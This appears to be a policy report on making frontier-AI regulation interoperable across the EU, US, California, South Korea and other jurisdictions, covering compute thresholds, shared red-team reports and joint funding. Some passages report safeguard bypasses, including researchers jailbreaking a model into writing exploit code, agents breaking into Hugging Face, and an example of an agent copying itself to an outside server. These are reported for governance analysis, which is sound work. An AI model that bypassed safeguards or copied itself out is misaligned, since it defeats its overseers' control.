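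The proposed label is too narrow for frontier models. Its three core measures are bias, energy use and the origin of the data. A regulator could not tell from these whether a model could help to build a weapon or escape human control. The format allows extra sections, but researchers would first have to agree on how to measure those dangers.

Labels could still spread without a treaty. Wasi and colleagues point to the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, which the US government made a condition of some contracts. They expect large public buyers to require AI labels within one to two years and cloud companies to settle on a common version after about three. They think ISO and IEC might adopt it after four or five. They have not tested the label with regulators, and the timetable depends on large governments acting first.

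### One red-team report and three regulators

The value of a common format depends on how much of a document a second regulator could use. In an invented example, a red team of outsiders spent three weeks before a model's release trying to make it do something dangerous. The team tried 40 scenarios ten times each, in English and French, and succeeded 12 times. The developer wants to use the team's report in the EU, California and South Korea. The table compares the report's contents with the legal duties in each place.

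| Part of the report | EU AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services | South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version, hash and test dates | Reuse | Reuse | Reuse |
| Testers' tools, time and access to the model | Reuse | Reuse | Reuse |
| Prompts, transcripts and raw results | Reuse | Reuse, though the law asks only for summaries | Reuse, but probably ask for tests in Korean |
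| Who the testers were and who paid them | Ask whether they meet the code's conditions for independence | Reuse | Reuse |
| Judgement that the risk is acceptable | Ask again, using the limits in the developer's EU framework | Ask again, using the limits in its Californian framework | Ask again, as part of the developer's risk assessment |
| Risks from use inside the company | Ask for separate evidence where relevant | Ask for a separate summary | Ask for separate evidence, because the duty covers the whole lifecycle |
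| Changes to the model since the test | Ask for an update | Ask for an update | Ask for an update |

The regulators could share almost everything the testers observed, which is the most expensive part to produce. Each regulator would still ask whether the risk is acceptable, because each law leaves that decision to a different process. They would also ask about anything the testers did not examine, such as Korean prompts or the company's internal use.

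Raw results are easier to reuse than percentages. In the example, 12 successes in 400 attempts give a rate of 3%. If those successes came from eight of the 40 scenarios, the team broke the model's safeguards in 20% of scenarios. A regulator that received only the 3% figure could not work out the 20% figure. However, the transcripts contain 12 working attacks, so the developer can send them only to authorities that can keep them secret.

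### How far the shipping-container analogy holds

Wasi and colleagues compare their label to the standard shipping container, which made it much cheaper to move goods between ships, trains and lorries. The comparison works well for the label's format, because a crane can lift a container whatever is inside, and a regulator's software could read a label whatever model it describes. Regulators would still apply their own limits, just as customs officers still decide which goods may enter their country.

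The container analogy is much weaker for the model itself. The three teams in the International Network's first joint exercise got clearly different reading scores from the same model, whereas two people measuring a container would get the same length.

If governments agree on a limit for "dangerous hacking ability" before they agree on a test, they will repeat a problem the EU had with nanomaterials, and hacking ability is much harder to measure than particle size. In 2011 the European Commission recommended classifying a substance as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles measured between 1 and 100 nanometres, but there was no agreed way to measure them. According to Faveri and colleagues, different techniques led to conflicting classifications of identical materials. An EU project with 29 partners in 11 countries then assessed more than 40 techniques, wrote 23 detailed procedures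 and built software to help laboratories choose between them.

A model can also change after testing. Lee and colleagues note that a company may build a product on another developer's model, which can then change without notice and invalidate the earlier evidence. A hash on a label would reveal a change to the weights but not to the system prompt, filters or tools, so the label would need to identify the whole configuration that the evaluators tested.

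Under a 1972 convention, owners must have a new shipping container examined within five years and then at least every 30 months, unless they follow an approved programme of continuous examination. A frontier model can change several times in a month, so a fixed schedule would suit it badly. Governments could instead recognise a result only for the configuration tested and let the recognition lapse when the developer makes a significant change. The developer could keep the recognition by repeating a short set of agreed tests, which would cost less than a new evaluation but would miss any danger those tests do not cover.

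## Why standards fail to match between jurisdictions

Two governments can accept each other's results only for models that both of them regulate, and their laws do not select the same models.

### Compute, revenue and capability thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). This classification brings the strictest duties. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. California's SB 53 starts at 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's final text uses the same two figures. South Korea's decree also sets the threshold at 10^26 but adds conditions on how advanced the model is and how seriously it could affect people.

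Suppose a company trains a model with 250 billion parameters (its weights) on 20 trillion tokens. A common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is therefore:

6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 operations

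That is three times the European threshold and less than a third of the Californian one. In the EU, the company must evaluate the model and report serious incidents, while California does not count it as a frontier model. To reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations, the company would have to train the same model on about 67 trillion tokens.

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only the parameters used. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion per token needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. Someone who entered the full trillion would get 1.2 × 10^26 and wrongly conclude that the Californian law applied.

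California and the EU count compute differently when one company further trains another's model. Suppose a second company takes an open-weight model that required 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. California counts the original run together with later modifications, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the second company has probably become a frontier developer. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if it adds more than a third of the original compute. The second company added about 22%, so it would probably have no duties as a model provider in the EU.

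The US executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2026) defines the models it covers by capability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Compute, revenue and biological risks play no part in the definition. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, but neither the developer nor a foreign regulator can tell from the published text.

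The table applies these rules to three invented models.

| Model | EU AI Act (strictest duties) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | South Korea (safety duties) | US executive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 × 10^25 operations; developer's revenue $20 billion; ordinary hacking ability | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| B: 2 × 10^26 operations; revenue $200 million; ordinary hacking ability | Covered | Covered, with lighter duties | Not covered | Covered if it meets the other conditions | Probably not covered |
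| C: 8 × 10^24 operations; revenue $5 billion; exceptional hacking ability | Only if the Commission designates it | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |

Model C may be the most dangerous of the three, yet it falls below every compute threshold. A company could build such a model by training a small model on the answers of a stronger one.

Legislators like compute because a developer can calculate it before training, when there is still time to plan security. But it is a rough guide to danger. Capability is closer to what governments care about, though nobody can measure it until a model exists, and the score depends on the test. Revenue shows whether a company can afford the paperwork and has little to do with what its model can do.

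Two governments with different compute thresholds could quickly agree on one number if they had the political will. If one government uses a compute threshold and the other uses a classified hacking test, they can't settle on a number in between. They would have to agree to cover any model that meets either condition, or one would have to change its law.

### The same words for different dangers

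Under the AI Act, a systemic risk is one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The EU's code of practice lists four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, instead uses the term for risks that come from widespread use across society, such as mass job losses. It classes help with weapons as "misuse".

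The definition of "catastrophic" varies as much. California's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, apply to a single incident. Qiao and colleagues use the word only for harm that is widespread, hard to reverse and potentially a threat to humanity's long-term survival.

| Invented event | One label | Another label |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | "Systemic" under the AI Act | "Misuse" in the International AI Safety Report |
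| An agent with no human oversight steals $2 billion from a bank | "Catastrophic" in California | A criminal or critical-system risk for Qiao and colleagues |
| Agents carry out 100 unrelated thefts of $20 million each | Not "catastrophic" in California, because no single incident is large enough | A criminal risk for Qiao and colleagues |
| A simple program sorts job applications | "High-risk" under the AI Act | Far below "High" in OpenAI's safety framework, which grades dangerous capabilities |

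The EU and South Korea use "high-impact" to mean different things. The EU's AI Act applies the strictest duties to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In South Korea, "high-impact AI" means systems used in sensitive fields such as health care, lending and recruitment. A translator who treats the two terms as equivalent could direct a frontier developer to rules meant for uses such as hiring software.

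Officials can avoid most of these mistakes by exchanging descriptions of events instead of category names. For example, "An agent copied itself to an outside server; no known damage" means the same in Brussels and Seoul, even if the authorities there classify the event differently. The categories still matter within each jurisdiction because they determine which legal duties apply.

### Standards that arrive after the models

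In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Their committees missed the original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 the two organisations adopted emergency measures to finish the main standards by the last quarter of 2026. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, so companies would have had to comply before they had the standards meant to explain how.

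The EU postponed its rules for AI in uses such as recruitment by 16 months, to December 2027. The delay gives companies more time but widens the gap with South Korea, where duties for high-impact AI have applied since January 2026. A company that sells the same hiring tool in both places must document it for Korea nearly two years before it has to comply in Europe. If the European standard requires different evidence, the company will have to redo part of the work.

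The postponement affects frontier model developers indirectly, although it did not change their duties under EU law. A hospital or employer that builds a high-risk system on a frontier model will need technical information from the model's developer, and neither side yet has a settled list of what that information should include.

Models change much faster than standards. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, released Mythos 5 on 9 June and had a Mythos 5.1 by late September. At that rate, it could produce five or six more versions during the EU's 16-month delay. If a standard names particular tests, every current model may already pass them.

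Bills and executive orders can also lapse or be revoked while other countries are adapting to them. Faveri and colleagues describe two cases: Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which died when Parliament was prorogued, and President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Anyone who had matched a national framework to either text had to start again.

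### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Companies get notice of rule changes that follow a timetable, but on 12 June 2026 the US government changed the rules for two frontier models within hours, affecting every country where people used them.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the company received an export control directive that barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

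The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* notes that the cause is disputed, with some people blaming Anthropic for sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.

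Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

Before Fable 5 launched, the US government and the UK AI Security Institute both helped test its safeguards, and no tester found a method that broke them across a wide range of tasks. One of the two governments still withdrew the model for users in both countries. The two governments had not agreed how serious a flaw must be to justify a recall. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over one narrow flaw would, if applied to everyone, stop almost all new releases, but it accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process.

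The company is now drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale on which the Amazon finding would score low. Even so, governments could use the four criteria to explain their decisions to each other. If the US had rated the flaw high on the first criterion, British testers could have checked that rating by trying the same task on weaker models. Governments would still need to agree on the score that triggers a recall, and they are most likely to differ on that.

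### Who counts as a trusted partner

The "trusted partners" scheme that G7 leaders discussed at Évian would have exempted a limited number of partners from the ban, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that these partners could be countries or companies. President Macron argued that wider access was in America's own interest, since nobody would buy American AI that might be switched off at any moment.

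The White House had already used the same phrase, "trusted partners", in its executive order with a different meaning. In the order, trusted partners are organisations that the government and a developer jointly choose to receive a model before its general release. The government may have access for up to 30 days before they do. A foreign testing institute that qualified as a partner could therefore still receive the model a month after its American counterpart, and one that did not qualify might have to wait for the public release.

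The end of the export controls removed the immediate need for the G7 exemption, but the US still controlled access. A few days later, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Washington as deciding which NATO allies could use the models most capable of hacking. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* found in September that American companies were also keen to join the programme and confused about it.

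Such access can be fragile, as the UK found. In late September the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and others to stop giving models to the UK AI Security Institute, arguing that American models should be checked in the US first. The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), citing The Telegraph and Politico, reports that the US had reversed its decision by 12 October. For about two weeks, the institute with the closest working relationship to its American counterpart could not rely on seeing new American models. An institute in a smaller country would have had less influence to get the decision reversed.

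At Évian, the G7 leaders also endorsed common standards for assessing AI models. Bitter (2026) points out in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that members were at the same time spending heavily to become less dependent on the US. The two aims can conflict. Each new national developer gives its government a reason to keep test results secret, but a country with no developer has little to offer in exchange for access.

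### A testing framework nobody can compare

Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House finished its voluntary testing framework on 3 August 2026 but did not disclose the document, the measures it uses or the starting date. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, wrote that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers, who has read it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

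Most methods for making standards work together fail when the standards are secret. Nobody can write a crosswalk between two standards without seeing both texts. If a European regulator learns only that a system "passed the US test", it cannot tell how hard the test was or whether it covered anything besides hacking.

Some secrecy is justified, because published test questions can end up in training data and a detailed list of dangerous tasks would help attackers. In September, 28 organisations, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, accepted this point in a letter to President Trump published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They still wanted the framework's standards, requirements and structure made public, and warned that sharing it only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. According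 to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), this was already happening.

The Center for American Progress goes further and calls the arrangement a licensing system in disguise. Its main evidence is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two weeks after the government imposed the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited for approval before a general release in July. The executive order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing, and no law required OpenAI to agree. But the published order is a poor guide to how the system works in practice, which a foreign regulator needs to know.

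The government could publish the test categories, the scoring method and the threshold for each category while keeping the questions classified. Allies could then build equivalent tests and compare results on a few older models.

### Unequal capacity

A government may receive full test results but have nobody who can judge them. Qiao and colleagues looked for evidence of such capacity in 24 countries, 13 of them high-income. They divided their 22 indicators into 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents, and searched for public documents that answered each one. For each indicator, they placed each country in one of five tiers, and they described the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

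| Indicator | Share of countries with stable arrangements | Approximate number out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies and sharing test methods | More than half | 13 or more |
| Red-teaming, system tests and safety audits | Fewer than 40% | 9 at most |
| Mutual recognition, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement | Fewer than 30% | 7 at most |
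| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter | 6 |
| Limiting what deployed systems can do | About a fifth | 5 |

Mutual recognition depends on governments being able to recheck each other's test results, but many more countries can write a standard than can do those rechecks. The 24 countries form 276 possible pairs. If nine of them can run serious tests, both countries can do so in only 36 pairs, or 13%. In the other 240, at least one government would have to trust results it could not check.

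The figures should be read with some caution. The World Internet Conference is based in Beijing, and everyone in the writing group works for it or for another Chinese institution. One of the three leaders is from Cambridge, and the contributors include European researchers and the British Standards Institution. But they also include Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, which are subject to Chinese AI rules.

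The choice of questions favours some legal systems. A country gets credit for requiring approval or registration before a system is released, as China does for some services. Rules count only if they deal specifically with AI, so a country that applies general cybersecurity law to AI companies can look less prepared than it is.

These biases affect comparisons between countries more than the overall pattern. A committee can write a standard, but red-teaming requires specialists, computers and access to models, so one would expect a gap between the two. The income comparison is less reliable because the poorest group contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, so one country's result changes that group's figure on an indicator by 33 percentage points.

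### One common standard or several?

People who favour different national rules worry that a common standard will be only as strict as its most reluctant member will accept. Common Criteria members did lower their general limit for recognition in 2014, and the companies that signed in Paris accepted less testing than the September Call requested.

They also fear that early mistakes will become permanent. According to Faveri and colleagues, copying an existing rule keeps things simple but entrenches it, while writing a different one adds complexity but leaves room for improvement. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10^26 operations. The order is no longer in force, but California, New York and South Korea all have the same figure in their rules, even though a model like C can be dangerous with a tenth of that compute.

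When jurisdictions have different rules, observers can also compare how well those rules work. After the break-in at Hugging Face, comparing how the European and Californian reporting laws dealt with the incident exposed weaknesses in both.

Supporters of a common standard argue first that duplicate standards are wasteful. Faveri and colleagues cite databases of more than 200 American AI laws and regulations and more than 1,400 AI-related standards, and report that companies are unsure which ones to follow. Duplication hurts small companies most. If compliance cost $2 million a year in each of ten jurisdictions, the total would be 10% of annual revenue for a company that earns $200 million, but only 0.1% for one that earns $20 billion. Complicated rules can therefore protect the largest developers from competition, even when this is unintended.

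The second argument is that companies will choose the easiest regime, and they have some freedom to do so. A developer can keep a research model outside the EU, and in 2024 Meta did not license its multimodal Llama 3.2 models to users based there, after complaining of an unpredictable regulatory environment. But a company cannot escape the AI Act by moving its headquarters, because the law applies to companies that sell in the EU wherever they are based. Most leading American developers have also stayed in California since SB 53 took effect, but its duties are light, so this is weak evidence that companies would stay under stricter rules.

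In the June withdrawal, the strictest rule prevailed instead. The US banned only foreigners, but Anthropic could not separate them from its other users, so the ban in effect applied to everyone. Whether companies drift towards the easiest or the strictest regime therefore depends partly on what they can separate. They can easily choose where to do research and when to launch in each market, but running a separate version of a frontier model for every country, with its own training and safeguards, is much harder.

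Much of the dispute also depends on whether a common standard is a minimum or a maximum. A minimum lets members add stricter rules, so even a modest one cannot weaken a strict country's law. An agreement can weaken that law if it obliges the country to admit any model approved elsewhere or forbids it to require more. The American argument over state AI laws is largely about this distinction, since a federal standard that overrode SB 53 would be a maximum.

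The case for sharing definitions and measurement methods is stronger if each government still sets its own limits. A common way of counting compute or scoring a jailbreak would remove much of the duplicated work without forcing the EU to accept California's threshold. Shared methods can also entrench mistakes, so governments would need to review them together on a fixed date. At present, the Commission can change the EU's compute threshold through a delegated act, while California's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year that only the state's legislature can adopt. The two thresholds could therefore diverge again even if they matched today.

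## Who pays for a joint programme and who runs it

Shared methods of measuring compute or scoring a jailbreak would reduce work for regulators in many countries, but each government has a reason to hope that another will pay to develop them.

### Why countries spend too little on their own

Suppose a new tool for testing hacking ability costs €10 million and would be worth €4 million to each of five countries. A country that bought it alone would lose €6 million, so none does. But the tool is worth €20 million to the five together, and if they split the cost equally, each pays €2 million and comes out €2 million ahead.

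The difficulty is that a country can use a published tool without helping to pay for it. The table shows what happens if only some of the five contribute.

| Countries that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain for each payer | Net gain for each country that does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10 million | −€6 million | €4 million |
| 2 | €5 million | −€1 million | €4 million |
| 3 | €3.3 million | €0.7 million | €4 million |
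| 4 | €2.5 million | €1.5 million | €4 million |
| 5 | €2 million | €2 million | No such country |

If four countries have already committed, the fifth gains €4 million by staying out and only €2 million by joining. Economists call this free-riding. All five can reason this way, and if they all wait for the others, nobody buys the tool.

The simplest remedy is a conditional pledge, in which each country pays only if all five do. A country that refuses gets nothing instead of €4 million, so it does better by paying. The countries could also restrict the tool to those that paid. That would work for a service such as an alert desk, but it makes less sense for a safety test, because if a country outside the group misses a dangerous model, the resulting cyberattack may still hit the countries that paid.

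Free-riding matters less when one country benefits enough to pay for everything. If the tool were worth €12 million to the UK, the UK would buy it alone and the other four would use it for free. Real governments are less sure what a safety tool is worth to them, so they can easily understate its benefit when they divide the cost.

### What governments have pooled so far

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend and remain under human control. The project started with over £15 million. New partners added £12 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

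The UK, Canada and Australia contribute through public bodies. The other partners include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft, and several charities and investment funds. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funded projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, with an average of £450,000 (£27 million divided among 60 projects).

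The projects are mostly long-term research. Economists at Yale and MIT, for example, are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. LawZero, a non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. This research may make future models safer, but its funding does not cover testing this year's models or responding to incidents at night.

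The British government promised a second funding round for summer 2026. The UK AI Security Institute later closed applications and wrote that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants (*The Alignment Project*). A university can't easily hire researchers for five-year projects if it doesn't know whether the fund will reopen.

At the International Network's first meeting, in November 2024, governments and private foundations announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as deepfakes. South Korea pledged $7.2 million over four years. The US pledge of $3.8 million was to come through its foreign aid agency, USAID, which the next administration closed in July 2025. The money was held in separate national and private budgets, so no common body could move it to another problem or replace a contributor that left.

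Joint programmes have small budgets compared with the AI industry's spending. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million, less than half the reported cost of training GPT-4. But some useful joint work is cheap. An alert desk with two people on duty at all hours needs about 12 staff, allowing for holidays and illness. At £100,000 each, they would cost £1.2 million a year, or £120,000 for each of ten countries. The desk would need this money every year, and a single round of research grants would not provide that.

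### Grants, levies and payment in kind

Voluntary grants are the quickest way to start a joint programme because nobody has to pass a law. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, it invited other governments, philanthropists and companies to contribute research grants, cloud computing or venture funding for start-ups. But contributors can leave whenever their priorities change.

A levy, which is a compulsory charge on developers, would produce a steadier income and make the companies whose products create the need for oversight pay for it. For example, a charge of 0.02% on combined annual revenue of $200 billion would raise $40 million a year.

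Under its Digital Services Act, the EU already charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them. The law caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide annual net income. Meta objected that a company making a loss could pay nothing, however many users it had. The same formula would work badly for frontier AI, because a developer can be very large and still lose money. A charge on revenue or training compute would avoid this problem.

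The European case also shows that a levy needs a sound legal basis. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method of calculation in the wrong type of legal act. An international body would find it harder to establish a legal basis because it usually has no power to tax. Each government would have to collect the levy at home and pass on an agreed share. The governments would also have to agree which of them charges a company that trains its models in one country and sells them in many.

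Companies can contribute computing time for researchers instead of money. The Alignment Project offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, the technology news site DIGIT reported at the project's launch. Developers also run their own schemes. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service per safety project on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

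Many academic researchers lack computing time, which a company can provide for less than it charges customers. Credits worth £1 million at list price might cost the supplier half that. But credits can't be used to pay salaries, and they tie the research to one company's service. If the research examines that company's own models, the company may also be able to see what the researchers are running before they publish.

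### When developers help to pay their overseers

OpenAI contributed about 21% of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic is also a partner. The institute that runs the fund also tests both companies' models. The fund and the testing are separate, and nobody has shown that contributions have affected a test. But the institute could worry that publishing a damaging finding would put a company's next contribution at risk, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that worry had softened the wording.

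Advisers' ties to other organisations can also influence a programme. The project's advisory board includes a research scientist from Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, which won a grant. Expert reviewers and a separate moderation board assessed the full proposals, so a seat on the advisory board does not by itself give someone a vote on funding. Specialists in a small field often have such ties, which makes it more important to publish who took part in each decision.

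Philanthropic funding can still depend on the success of AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood Research, which helped METR investigate the agents that broke into Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. The funder's next wave of money, up to $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies' stock market listings. Redwood took no money from OpenAI under this arrangement, but the wider supply of safety funding would grow if investors valued AI companies highly.

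A company must pay a levy no matter what the evaluator concludes, so the evaluator's funding depends less on its findings. Governments could get part of the same benefit from voluntary contributions by requiring companies to commit several years ahead, pooling the money and letting a public body choose the evaluators. Public money also creates a conflict of interest when a government wants a national developer to succeed. Contributions from several countries reduce this problem, because an evaluator can then survive losing one government's support.

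### The bodies that could run a programme

No existing body combines broad membership with the power to examine a frontier model and stop its release. Some of the bodies proposed below would have that power, but most of them would depend on the US.

| Body | Members | Main powers | Access to models | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network (at work) | Nine countries and the EU | Agrees test methods and runs joint tests | Each member relies on its own laws or agreements with companies | None of its own |
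| World AI Cooperation Organization (being set up in Shanghai) | 38 founding members | Harmonises technical standards and supports open-source AI | Not among its listed functions | Not among its listed functions |
| "Technology stability board" (Canadian proposal) | Under discussion in the G7 and G20 | Evaluates models before release | Undecided | Undecided |
| UN institution (sought in the September Call) | Potentially all UN members | Sets standards, enables verification and convenes states | Undecided | Undecided |
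| US federal agency (Dario Amodei, Anthropic) | US only | Tests models and can block a release | By law | Immediate ban on release |
| Standards body (Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind) | US-led, with federal oversight | Reviews models before release | Voluntary at first | Possible loss of market access later |
| International forum (Sam Altman, OpenAI) | US-led | Certifies countries, companies and safety standards | Through certification | Loss of access to frontier models and markets |
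| International AI Agency (Haydn Belfield, University of Cambridge) | States | Sets safeguards, monitors compliance and shares benefits | Tests and data centre audits | Ban on importing advanced chips |

The UK took over as coordinator of the International Network in December 2025, when the members met in San Diego. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes a remit limited to the science of measurement and evaluation. A coordinator can propose an exercise and chase late contributions, but it can't order a member to share a model or a result.

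The Network has a practical advantage over the proposals because its members have already tested models together and know where their methods differ. But membership does not guarantee access to models. In autumn 2026 the White House could interrupt the British institute's supply of American models, even though both countries were members.

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said on 22 September that he had discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts. The board would evaluate models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis.

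An AI board modelled on the Financial Stability Board would be weaker than the one Solomon described. The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, reviews how members carry out agreed reforms, and publishes the results. Its decisions are not legally binding, and it does not approve banks' products before launch. An AI board that evaluated models would need laboratories, secure computers and specialists from the start. A board that followed the financial model more closely could instead review whether national institutes were testing models properly, which would cost much less and require no access to model weights.

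**A UN institution**

The September Call's signatories want any new institution to build on existing mechanisms. The UN General Assembly created two in August 2025, a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue among governments. The panel can assess published evidence but can't demand a company's test records.

Universal membership would give a say to countries without an AI developer, but it would also give power to the states most able to obstruct. The US and China each pay about a fifth of the UN's regular budget and hold a veto in the Security Council, the only UN organ that can impose sanctions on an unwilling state. Without US and Chinese support, a new institution could still collect incident reports or train officials, but it could not verify what US and Chinese developers were doing.

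### The organisation in Shanghai

China and 28 other countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that it is outside the UN system, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of a 2023 Chinese initiative.

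The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia and Cuba. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania. None of the countries named here belongs to the International Network.

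RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source AI, with no mention of inspections or penalties. RCC is a regional communications body to which six of WAICO's founders belong. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, so members can expect some practical help even if WAICO never tests a frontier model.

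On 6 November China became the first country to ratify the agreement. Three days later its foreign ministry said that the organisation had 38 founding members and would focus on cooperation and training for the Global South, according to Xinhua. The organisation was still being set up, so nobody can yet judge its work.

WAICO could complicate a joint programme if it develops its own tests and standards without reference to those of the International Network, because developers and regulators would then have another set of rules to account for. But it could also help countries that have no testing institute to examine Chinese open-weight models. WAICO and the Network could begin by testing one such model on the same tasks, which would not require either to share secrets.

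### What three company leaders want

In summer 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for outside testing of frontier models before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares their plans, each of which starts from a different existing regulator.

Amodei proposes an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the US and can ground them. From its first day, the agency could block the release of an AI model. This is the strongest of the three plans within the US, but the agency would have no authority over a model that a foreign company kept abroad, and other governments would have no vote in its decisions.

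Aviation also shows the risk of relying on another country's certificate. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and regulators elsewhere largely relied on the FAA's approval. Two crashes killed 346 people. After the second, in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the US did. Governments that relied on one American AI agency would need enough expertise to notice when it was wrong and the legal power to act before it did.

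Hassabis prefers a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. They have to join it and pay its fees, and a federal agency supervises its rules. His standards body would start with voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition of selling a model. Industry funding could pay the salaries needed to hire good specialists. But FINRA can put a stockbroker out of business by expelling it, whereas a voluntary AI body could not stop an uncooperative developer from leaving.

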